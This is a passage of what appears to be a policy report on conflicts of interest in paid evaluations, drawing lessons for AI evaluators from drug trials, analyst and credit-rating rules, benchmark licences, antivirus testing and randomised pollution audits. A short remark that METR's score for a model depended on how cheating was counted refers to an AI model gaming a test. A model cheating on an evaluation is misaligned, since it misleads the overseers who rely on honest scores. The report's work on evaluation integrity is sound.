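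A sponsor can also choose which outcome or analysis to report. When the company's employees reanalysed Dong's data, they agreed that the products were bioequivalent on her method. They then subtracted each patient's starting hormone level, which made the products look different. Dong's team had rejected that correction, partly because it produced negative amounts of hormone. Testing more outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

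A sponsor can also leave a result unpublished or publish it late. Rennie considers Dong's case extreme, but cites a survey of about 2,100 academic life scientists in which almost 20% had delayed results by more than six months. Of those, 28%, or roughly one in twenty of all the scientists surveyed, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether the researchers or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

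### What sponsors' contracts allow

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues compared the protocols of 44 company-initiated Danish trials from 1994–95 with the resulting papers. In half of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the papers mentioned these constraints, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post that summarises the study. By 2004 the share of protocols with ownership or approval terms had risen to 61%.

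Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer Danish trials in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021). These studies and Kasenda's figures cover almost two decades, during which the share of protocols with some constraint hardly changed.

| Trials approved | Where | Protocols counted | With a constraint on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
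| 1994–95 | Denmark | 44 | 40 (91%) |
| 2000–03 | Switzerland, Germany, Canada | 456 that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) |
| 2004 | Denmark | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| 2012–13 | Denmark | 32 with full company funding | 29 (91%) |

The last column overstates the problem because it includes sponsors who could only read a paper and comment, which is a reasonable request. Sponsors had more worrying powers in some of the 42 trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied (the 32 in the table and ten with partial company funding). Researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13 trials, and the sponsor could delay publication in 21 and stop the trial early for any reason in 23.

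None of the patients' consent documents mentioned these constraints, though many people join trials because they want to help others. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems without knowing about OpenAI's access were in a similar position, with much less at stake.

### The journal editors' disclosure form

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has a standard form on which authors declare their ties. Under the time limits reproduced in ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, authors must report all support for the work itself, however old, and any other relevant relationship from the past 36 months. They should interpret "relevant" broadly, so someone writing about high blood pressure should declare ties to any maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article doesn't mention its drugs.

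ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* calls for each article to name the sponsor, explain its role in the design, analysis and writing, and state any restrictions on publication. It treats deliberately omitting a relationship that the disclosure form asks about as misconduct.

Authors have been much better at naming funders than at describing the funders' powers. Kasenda and colleagues found 268 published trials whose protocols contained a publication agreement they could read, and 197 of the papers (74%) did not mention it. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols restricted them. Those trials began more than twenty years ago, so practice may have improved, but TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, reported that the Cochrane reviewers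 thought journals often failed to enforce the rule on sponsors' roles.

### Access to data and control of publication

In 2001 the editors went beyond disclosure and announced, in ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, that they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Under the current rules, authors should avoid agreements that allow either, and a journal may ask to see the contract in confidence. In January 2026 the committee added a section on authors' access to data (ICMJE, 2026). Contracts for sponsored research should now explicitly provide that access. When academics work with a company, at least one academic should have seen the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis.

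The Danish trials from 2012–13 suggest that the 2001 announcement changed contracts very little. One reason may be that editors can act only on papers they receive, and suppressed studies are never submitted. Strict enforcement could even have helped Boots in Dong's case, if *JAMA* had read her contract in 1994 and rejected the paper because Boots had a veto. The rule is useful only if researchers know about it before they sign, when they can tell a sponsor that no good journal will publish the work on those terms.

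Limits on review time are easier to write into a contract. According to Springer Healthcare's summary, Good Publication Practice, a set of guidelines for company-sponsored research, recommends limiting the sponsor's review to 30 days. The University of California allowed the same period for comments in the 1980s.

### Registration before the first patient

The editors' strongest rule requires researchers to announce a trial before they know its results. For trials that began on or after 1 July 2005, ICMJE journals required registration in a public database before the first patient enrolled. The entry has 24 items, including the primary outcome, the result the researchers commit in advance to treating as the main one. Readers can then see whether a trial was never published, or whether the paper emphasizes a different outcome from the one the researchers planned. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*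 points out that registering a trial only when submitting the paper achieves none of this.

Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, checked 434 papers from 2024 and found that about 83% gave a registration number. Of the 100 registered trials they examined more closely, 23 had registered late, and 25 of the 135 primary outcomes in the papers did not match the register. They found no substantive difference between company-funded trials and the rest.

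Journals that claim to follow the registration rule often publish trials that break it. Blanco, Loder and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Improper Clinical Trial Registration, Registration Deficiencies, and Publication Status*, traced 176 improperly registered trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ*. Journals later published 155 of them, including one in *The BMJ*, and 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the rule. When *The BMJ* asked the researchers behind 72 such trials whether they had registered in advance, 60 wrongly said yes.

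That is poor compliance with a rule that takes researchers perhaps an hour to follow. Having a register is still much better than having none, because Nelson and Blanco could count the late entries and switched outcomes only by comparing papers with a public record.

### Legal duties to report results

McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* explains that US law has required sponsors to report results as well as register trials since the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. For most trials of regulated drugs and devices beyond the earliest stage, the sponsor must submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, even if it never submits a paper to a journal.

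Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Report Clinical Trial* (2026) describes an FDA analysis which found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be subject to mandatory reporting had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March, the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The FDA can impose penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) notes that the messages were not formal enforcement.

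Even the full penalty might not deter a company with a lot to lose. If today's rule had applied to Dong's study, the results would have been due in December 1991. The fine for waiting until April 1997 would have been just under $20 million, or about 3% of annual sales in the levothyroxine market.

Britain introduced a similar duty on 28 April 2026. According to the MRC, the country's main public funder of medical research, a summary of a drug trial's data must be published within 12 months of the trial ending.

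### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI evaluators could use the disclosure form almost unchanged. Adding its 36-month period to AEF-1's checklist would cover recent jobs and other past ties. Even if some readers ignore disclosures, a standard form makes omissions easier to spot.

Dong was a drug expert with little knowledge of contracts, and nobody applied her university's good policy when she signed hers. An evaluator should therefore have someone other than the project's lead check every agreement for a clause that lets the company veto publication. It should also settle in advance who will pay for a lawyer if the company threatens to sue. The University of California backed down even though it is a large public institution, and a nonprofit with twenty staff would probably do so sooner.

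Registration needs more adapting. A register of AI evaluations could list the funder, the test, the score that the evaluator will treat as the main result, and the reporting deadline. Choosing that score in advance would have been useful for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. But medical editors reject entries that stay hidden in a "lock box" until a device is approved, and AI companies would want the same secrecy for unreleased models. A reasonable compromise is a sealed entry that opens on a fixed date, whether or not the company has launched the model.

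Medicine's deadlines are far too long for AI. Dong's results were still useful after six years because doctors were prescribing the same hormone, but AI companies can replace a model within weeks. A score published a year late describes a model that few people still use, so a long delay does almost as much damage as suppression. Late registration is useless in AI for the same reason. In Blanco's study, the trials that registered late were late by a median of six and a half months, and many AI evaluations would be over by then.

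Many AI tests are easier to repeat than drug trials. Dong's study took more than two years from contract to result, but if a benchmark's questions are public and customers can use the model, a second evaluator can check a funded score within days without the company's permission.

Drug trials and AI evaluations differ most in who can force a company to act. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, and it wants its trials in journals that doctors trust. No regulator requires most AI evaluations, and an AI company can announce a score on its own website without an editor's approval. Leaderboards and large customers could fill part of that gap by refusing scores from unregistered evaluations, though what happened to the papers *The BMJ* rejected suggests that a company would soon find a leaderboard with lower standards. Knoll held out for months after the *Wall Street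 Journal* exposed it, but gave way within weeks of the FDA's letter. An AI evaluator in Dong's position could go to a newspaper, but for most kinds of test it would have no agency like the FDA to turn to.

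## Analyst reports, credit ratings and product tests

Share buyers, lenders and software customers also rely on measurements that the measured company pays for, directly or indirectly. In securities research, a regulator can punish a firm for hiding a conflict of interest. AI evaluators are in a position closer to that of database and antivirus testers, who mostly work under licences and rules that the industry wrote for itself.

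### Analysts whose employers wanted the company's business

An equity analyst at an investment bank studies companies and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell their shares. The bank may also earn fees by helping those companies sell shares. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how this banking business corrupted analysts' research during the boom of the late 1990s. Analysts' pay depended partly on the banking revenue they helped bring in, and bankers implicitly promised potential clients favourable coverage. At one point analysts at banks and brokers were issuing 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell".

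Regulators introduced industry-wide rules starting in 2002. In 2003, ten large firms agreed to pay more than $1.4 billion and to separate their research from their banking. The current version of the rules is Rule 2241 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. The rule allows some conflicts if firms disclose them, but firms must avoid those that are "too pronounced to be cured by disclosure", according to the Federal Register's *Proposed Rule Change To Adopt FINRA Rule 2241* (2014). For example, bankers may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or review their draft reports.

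FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires a firm to disclose the remaining ties when it publishes the report, on the front page or on a page to which the front page refers. These ties include shares owned by the analyst or anyone in the analyst's household, a stake of 1% or more held by the firm, and payments from the company in the past 12 months. The firm must also disclose any banking fees that it expects to receive or intends to seek from the company in the next three months. A similar requirement to disclose expected income would suit AI evaluators, who may also be hoping for another contract.

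The rule has an exception that AI evaluators should not copy. A firm can publish a report without disclosing a tie if the disclosure would reveal confidential information about a specific future banking deal. An AI company could make the same argument about a contract to test an unannounced model. An evaluator that accepted this argument would be in the same position as Epoch AI in November 2024, when it had published a benchmark and had a funder it could not name.

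In any report with a rating, firms must also give the percentage of all their ratings that are buy, hold and sell, and the percentage of companies in each group that were recent banking clients. If clients made up 60% of a firm's buys and 5% of its sells, a reader could see that clients tended to get better ratings, which a disclosure about a single report could not show. An AI evaluator could publish its passes and failures in the same way, split by whether the company had paid. The numbers would be small for years because there are so few AI companies, and a higher pass rate among paying companies might only mean that they had better models, but the figures would take almost no work to produce.

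The rule on company review is the most useful part for an evaluation contract. It lets the company check a draft only for factual errors. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30*, the analyst's firm may send the company sections of the report, but not the summary, rating or price target. If the analyst then wants to change the rating or target, they must justify the change in writing, and the firm's legal or compliance staff must approve it. The firm keeps the drafts for three years. An AI evaluator could likewise send the company its description of the model and the test setup while withholding the score. This wouldn't work for a security flaw, because the company can't fix it without seeing the finding.

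### Quiet periods after a share offering

Firms that handle a company's sale of shares to the public may not publish research about the company for some days afterward. These quiet periods are embargoes imposed because of a conflict of interest, and they apply even when the report would fully disclose the conflict. FINRA shortened them in September 2015.

| Event | Firms affected | Before | Now, at least |
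|---|---|---|---|
| First sale of shares to the public | Managers of the sale | 40 days | 10 days |
| First sale of shares to the public | Other underwriters and dealers | 25 days | 10 days |
| Later sale of shares | Managers of the sale | 10 days | 3 days |
| End of a lock-up, which stops insiders from selling | Managers of the sale | 15 days before and after | None |

The old rule made the most conflicted firms, those with the most at stake in the sale, wait longest to give their opinion, so that other analysts could value the company first.

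FINRA made the change partly because it thought that separating analysts from bankers and making firms disclose their ties had done more for honest research than the quiet periods had. As evidence that these safeguards worked, it cited cases in which a manager's analyst had started coverage with a "hold" or even a "sell". FINRA also said that investors lost useful analysis during the quiet periods. Some underwriters had told it that companies released bad news around lock-ups, when the analysts who might have explained it had to keep quiet.

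Those cases seem to be exceptions. Jordan, Ritter and Wolf report in *The IPO Quiet Period Revisited* that analysts at the managing firms typically start with favourable recommendations as soon as the quiet period ends. Share prices rise in response, even though the recommendations are predictable. The embargo let independent analysts publish first, but it didn't make the conflicted analysts less favourable.

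The quiet periods don't apply to "emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below about $1 billion when they first sell shares. An analyst's firm can also publish early about significant news if its legal or compliance staff authorise the report. This is similar to releasing an urgent safety finding while the rest of an evaluation stays under embargo, except that someone other than the author must agree that the news is urgent, which is a sensible requirement.

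A similar quiet period for AI evaluations, with paid evaluators waiting ten days after a launch while unpaid ones published first, would probably work badly. Unpaid evaluators may have no access before launch and need most of those ten days to run their tests. Meanwhile, the company's own charts would circulate without outside results to compare them with. Securities law, by contrast, also restricts what a company can say around a share offering.

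### Whether the analyst rules worked

Of the ten studies of the reforms that GAO reviewed, six examined whether recommendations had become less optimistic, and five of the six found that they had. The ratio of buys to sells peaked at 35 to 1 and had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003. However, the share of buys started falling in mid-2000, as the boom was ending and two years before the first rules, so the reforms can't explain the whole decline.

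A better comparison is between analysts whose firms had recently sold a company's shares and analysts at other firms. Before the reforms, the first group was more likely to recommend buying those shares, but this bias largely disappeared afterwards. The studies disagreed about whether analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate and whether their recommendations became more useful to investors.

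The JOBS Act of April 2012 partly reversed the separation. It allowed analysts at firms selling an emerging growth company's shares to attend meetings with bankers and the company before the sale, but left the limits on analysts' pay in place. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018), in *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process*, compared these analysts with unaffiliated ones and with analysts covering larger companies that the change didn't affect. Relative to the comparison groups, the newly involved analysts became less accurate by 0.42% of the share price and more optimistic by a similar amount. Investors who bought when these analysts began coverage lost 3% to 4% by the company's next earnings announcement.

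The law firm blog Free Writings (2018) questioned how much analysts' involvement had differed before and after the Act. The Act also contained other provisions, but Dambra and colleagues tested for their effects and thought they were unlikely to explain the results. They cautioned that the results might not apply beyond young, growing companies.

If they are right, working closely with a company can bias an analyst even when the rules on pay don't change. That is a concern for embedded evaluators who refuse payment, such as METR's staff at Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because the analysts' employers still hoped for banking fees, while METR sells nothing to Anthropic. Even so, an embedded evaluator should disclose how closely its staff worked with the company's, as METR did in November 2026.

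Regulators have since loosened the rules further. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the remaining restrictions from the 2003 settlement, including a requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers communicated. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected. Cook, who runs FINRA, defended the decision on its behalf in *Time to Move On*. He argued that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement, and that the settlement had not stopped analysts at several of the firms it bound from improperly soliciting business in 2014. That example suggests that chaperones were not enough, but it doesn't show that they were useless. FINRA listed its research rules for streamlining in October 2026 but had not yet filed a proposal with the SEC.

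### How bond issuers came to pay for ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors were the first customers. In 1909 John Moody sold ratings of securities in a printed volume. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) reports that bond yields moved in response, even though no regulation required anyone to use the ratings.

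Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Nobody has established exactly why. One explanation is that photocopiers let investors easily share a ratings manual without paying for it. Another is that issuers were willing to pay because they needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions.

The four years between the two changes allowed an unusually clean test. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while it charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

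Comparing S&P with Moody's helps rule out the possibility that the bonds had become safer, which should have raised both agencies' ratings. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that posed greater conflicts of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had raised ratings only because it had decided its old standards were too strict, the increase should have been broader. In drug trials it is hard to separate a sponsor's influence from its choice of promising drugs, but here the payer changed while the kind of product stayed the same.

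*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) disputes the conclusion that S&P's ratings became worse. It reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and interprets the higher ratings as more informative. This may be because paying issuers share more information. The two studies don't completely contradict each other, because an agency could become more accurate on average and still be too generous to its most valuable clients.

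Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's investment position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

### The defence from reputation

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings argue that an agency's business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee would be worth losing it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises this argument and cites evidence against it from several papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues.

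The argument depends on how likely an agency is to be caught. In the earlier invented example, a favourable report was worth an extra $120,000 to an AI evaluator because it made another contract more likely. If being exposed as biased would cost the evaluator $3 million in future work, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of exposure is above 4%. The chance could easily be higher than that if anyone can repeat the test, but perhaps not if the questions are secret and the company has redacted the evidence.

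Reputation did not stop rating agencies from inflating their ratings of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their part in the crisis, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts. But the fees may not have been the main cause. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* puts more of the blame on regulators, who had tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings of their assets, so that a bank could benefit from a high rating whether or not it believed the rating.

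The same problem could arise in AI. Under the White House accord, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. If officials and customers check only that an auditor exists, a lenient auditor is as useful to the company as a strict one and causes it less trouble.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* also includes a theoretical model in which issuer-paid ratings work efficiently if the results must be disclosed. Without that requirement, issuers can ask for several ratings and reveal only the one they like, much as an AI company can test ten variants and publish the best score. In this model, the inefficiency comes from the freedom to suppress results, which supports giving evaluators a firm right to publish even when the measured company pays them.

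After 2008, the SEC added disclosure rules. With each rating, an agency must now publish a form stating whether the issuer, someone else or nobody paid for it, and whether the payer also bought other services. Issuers of complex securities, such as packages of mortgages, must also make the information they give their hired agency available to rival agencies, so that the rivals can publish their own ratings.

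The statement about payment probably changes few minds, because investors already knew that issuers paid for most ratings from the big agencies. They would learn more from the amounts, but *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* notes that fees are generally not disclosed. The rule on sharing information is the better one to copy. Under a similar rule, a company that gave a paid evaluator early access to a model would have to offer the same access to unpaid evaluators, although someone would still have to pay for their work.

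### Licences that forbid publishing a benchmark

Software vendors have used licence terms to control measurements they did not pay for. In 1982 the database researcher David DeWitt benchmarked several commercial systems, and Oracle's performed poorly. DeWitt later told Dyck, a writer for the trade magazine eWeek, that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, had phoned his department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university kept him, but Oracle then changed its licence to prohibit anyone from publishing benchmarks of its software without consent, and most of its competitors did the same, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021).

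People now call such a term a DeWitt clause. danluu (2014) quotes the version still in Oracle's licence three decades later: "You may not disclose results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior consent". Microsoft had a similar term for its SQL Server database, while IBM allowed customers to publish benchmark results.

A DeWitt clause binds even customers who paid for the software themselves and have no conflict of interest, so disclosing funding doesn't remove the restriction. Some testers respond by hiding the product names, which leaves buyers with a comparison they can't use. Others don't run the test, as Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* points out, so the number of refused requests understates the damage.

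A New York court ruled against one antivirus maker's version of the clause in 2003, after the state's attorney general sued, but the practice continued. By 2020 Amazon's cloud business was countering such clauses with its own terms, which required companies that benchmarked its services to let Amazon publish benchmarks of theirs, whatever their licences said. Databricks dropped its clause in 2021. Dicken, an employee of the database company PlanetScale, writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that PlanetScale also used to have one and that many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons.

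An AI evaluator should therefore read the company's ordinary customer terms as well as the evaluation contract, because one may ban publication that the other allows. AI companies might accept a reciprocal term like Amazon's, since they routinely publish rivals' scores next to their own.

### Database benchmarks that rivals can challenge

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body whose members include hardware and software makers, sets standard tests for database systems. The company that makes a system usually runs and pays for the test. The TPC then tries to make the company's result credible.

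TPC's *Submission Checklist* requires an independent auditor for the larger tests. The company chooses the auditor and must contact them before its performance runs. For the smaller tests, a board of TPC members may check the result instead. The company also writes a Full Disclosure Report on how it got the result. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, a summary of the rules for an older test, states that this report must be on file before the company announces anything. For the next 60 days, any member can challenge the result, and a technical board handles the challenge.

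Under a rule like that, OpenAI could not have announced o3's 25% on FrontierMath until it had filed a report on the computing it used and its access to the problems. Google and Anthropic could then have challenged the result. Rivals are biased, but they have the expertise to find faults and a strong reason to look for them. Their scrutiny also partly compensates for letting the company pick its own auditor, who may be hoping for more work.

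Enforcement is slower than one would expect from the rules. In June 2020 Nvidia published results from one of the TPC's tests and said its system was 37 times as fast as the previous record holder. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that the following January the TPC publicly accused Nvidia of altering the test and never submitting official results. By then the claim had circulated for about seven months, longer than the whole FrontierMath affair lasted. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

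The TPC lets people publish results from modified versions of its tests if they include a disclaimer that the results are not comparable with official ones. TPC guidance allows the disclaimer to be a footnote on the chart. The owner of an AI benchmark could similarly require anyone using the benchmark's name to include a line such as "The company ran this test itself and had seen the questions." Epoch could not have required this of OpenAI, because OpenAI owned most of the FrontierMath problems.

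### Antivirus tests and advance notice

The usual worry in antivirus testing is that a vendor will commission a favourable comparison. *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing*, from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), warns that a vendor may hire a "friendly" lab and have it choose a method or malware samples that guarantee a good result. AMTSO's members include both vendors and testers, and they approved a draft testing standard in 2017.

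Before testing starts, a lab that follows the standard publishes a test plan and notifies the vendors. It also commits to disclosing how the test was funded. Readers can therefore learn who the sponsor is before there are any results. The cover of the plan for AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2025) names AVLab itself as the sponsor.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) gives the dates for a test of eight vendors' products. The lab issued its notice on 20 May, started testing on 26 May and published the results on 24 August. The six days between notice and testing gave vendors enough time to object to an unfair plan, but probably not enough to redesign a product around it.

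Vendors can become "participants", which guarantees them certain rights in return for formal assurances about their conduct. Only two of the eight did so, and the lab tested the other six anyway. An earlier series, AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024*, had five participants and 19 other vendors. A vendor therefore can't avoid a bad result by declining to participate, whereas an AI company can by refusing access to an unreleased model.

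The standard's weakness is that it is voluntary. AMTSO can decline to recognise a test, but a lab that wants to hide its sponsor can publish without AMTSO's approval, and many buyers would not notice that the approval was missing.

### Consumer Reports

The American nonprofit Consumer Reports avoids most of these problems by paying for its own tests. It spends $33 million a year on testing and gets its money from members and donors, according to its *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*. It refuses free samples and uses secret shoppers to buy every product it rates, all from ordinary shops.

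Wikipedia's article on the organisation explains that buying anonymously protects against bribes and against manufacturers supplying a better-than-average sample. The second problem has also occurred in AI, where the version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Chatbot Arena was not the one the public could download. An evaluator that pays for an ordinary account under a name the company doesn't recognise at least tests what customers get. It also doesn't rely on free model use that the company could withdraw.

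Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy* bars companies from using its ratings in advertising. Manufacturers have less to gain from influencing a rating as a result, though they still want good ratings because members read them. An AI evaluator could adopt the same policy, but its results would reach fewer people.

The cost of testing need not rule out this approach for AI. METR's commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026 would cover Consumer Reports' testing for two years. Secret shoppers can check the claims a company makes at launch, but they can't inspect its safety practices. Because nobody can buy an AI model before it goes on sale, evaluators still need the company's cooperation to find a danger before launch.

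| Measurement | Who pays | When the tie must be shown | Who can block publication | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst reports | The analyst's firm, which may also earn fees from the company | In the report | Not the company; quiet periods only delay it | FINRA and the SEC |
| Credit ratings | Usually the issuer | With the rating | In effect the issuer, by not hiring the agency | SEC |
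| Tests under a DeWitt clause | Whoever runs the test | No rule | The vendor | The vendor, through its licence |
| TPC benchmarks | The company that submits the result | In a report filed before any announcement | The auditor or review board, if the result breaks the rules | TPC |
| AMTSO tests | A vendor or the lab | In the test plan or report | No vendor | AMTSO, for labs that volunteer |
| Consumer Reports | Members and donors | No company payment to show | No company | Consumer Reports itself |

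## When disclosure is not enough: changing who pays and who chooses the evaluator

A joint release leaves the company free to pick and pay its evaluator, and to hire somebody else next year if it dislikes the report.

This can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest, because some are stricter than others. Suppose the pass rates are the same as in the earlier example, but the lenient 30% of evaluators sincerely hold lower standards. If companies were assigned evaluators at random, a pass would mean a 72% chance that the system is good. If every company chose a lenient evaluator, that chance would fall to 60%, even if nobody altered a score and every report named its funder correctly.

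Six changes would each take some of that power away from the company, at a cost.

| Change | What the company can no longer do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator refuses company money | Threaten to withhold the next fee | Donors have to pay, and they have interests too |
| Companies pay into a shared fund | Reward or punish one evaluator directly | Somebody has to run the fund and resist its largest contributors |
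| A third party assigns the evaluator | Shop for a lenient one | The evaluator may know less about the company's systems |
| The evaluator gives up other business with the company | Use a larger contract as leverage | Firms with practical experience may drop out |
| Evaluators rotate | Build up a long, comfortable relationship | Each new team has to learn the systems again |
| An unfunded evaluator repeats the test with a holdout set | Rely on nobody checking | A second test and a supply of secret questions |

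### Random assignment of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for combining several of these changes comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and send the results to the state regulator.

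As safeguards, the scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below what the measurements should have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

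- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

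Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining.

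Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and for one common measure of water pollution it was almost seven times the legal limit, so 0.21 standard deviations of that measure is more than the limit itself. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

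The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the drop in false reports. The estimate depends partly on a few heavily polluting plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations.

Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. That fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit.

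### What the experiment can show about payment

Nobody can say how much of the 80% came from paying auditors out of a pool, because the researchers made other changes too. They changed how much auditors were paid, introduced random assignment and repeat readings and, in the second year, linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Paying auditors a flat fee from a pool doesn't stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they can still choose one. Repeat readings do little if a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work. And an auditor whom nobody checks can accept a bribe, whoever pays the official fee. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without the bonus for comparison. The rise in S&P's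 ratings after it began charging issuers is better evidence for the effect of changing only who pays.

Gujarat's regulator later kept the random assignment but not the central pool. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, reports that the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015. Plants still pay, but at a fixed cost, so they can no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the fee. This version is easier to run than a pool and may keep much of the benefit, but the experiment did not test it.

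AI companies could accept the same arrangement, paying a set price for an evaluator that someone else chooses. Assignments would have to last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an embedded evaluator has at least as much to learn. The results would also be harder to check than measurements of a plant's waste water, which any competent laboratory can repeat, because two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its developer.

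### Repeating AI tests with hidden questions

For tests with clear answers, a second evaluator that takes no company money could recheck a random sample of reports, as the engineering colleges did. If it rechecks 20% of reports and an evaluator has distorted ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is checked. If only two are distorted, the chance falls to 36%. An AI evaluator may finish only a few large reports a year, whereas each of Gujarat's audit teams could handle up to 15 plants, so the checkers would need to cover a larger share.

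A holdout set stops being secret if the company can record the questions as its model answers them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to prevent this, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used to test Google's Gemini. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and the hardware confirmed that the approved code was running. The encrypted questions and the model then went into an enclave, a sealed part of Google's computing system. This kept Google from reading the questions and AVERI from copying the model. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

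AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The method protects the questions, but readers benefit from a repeated test only if the second evaluator also has the right to publish. The holdout set must also be large enough to reveal a modest unfair advantage. FrontierMath's was too small, and a bigger one would have meant paying mathematicians for many more problems.

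### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. It ignored signs of fraud, as Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie recount in Tech Policy Press. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions, but the US Congress still let companies pay their own auditors.

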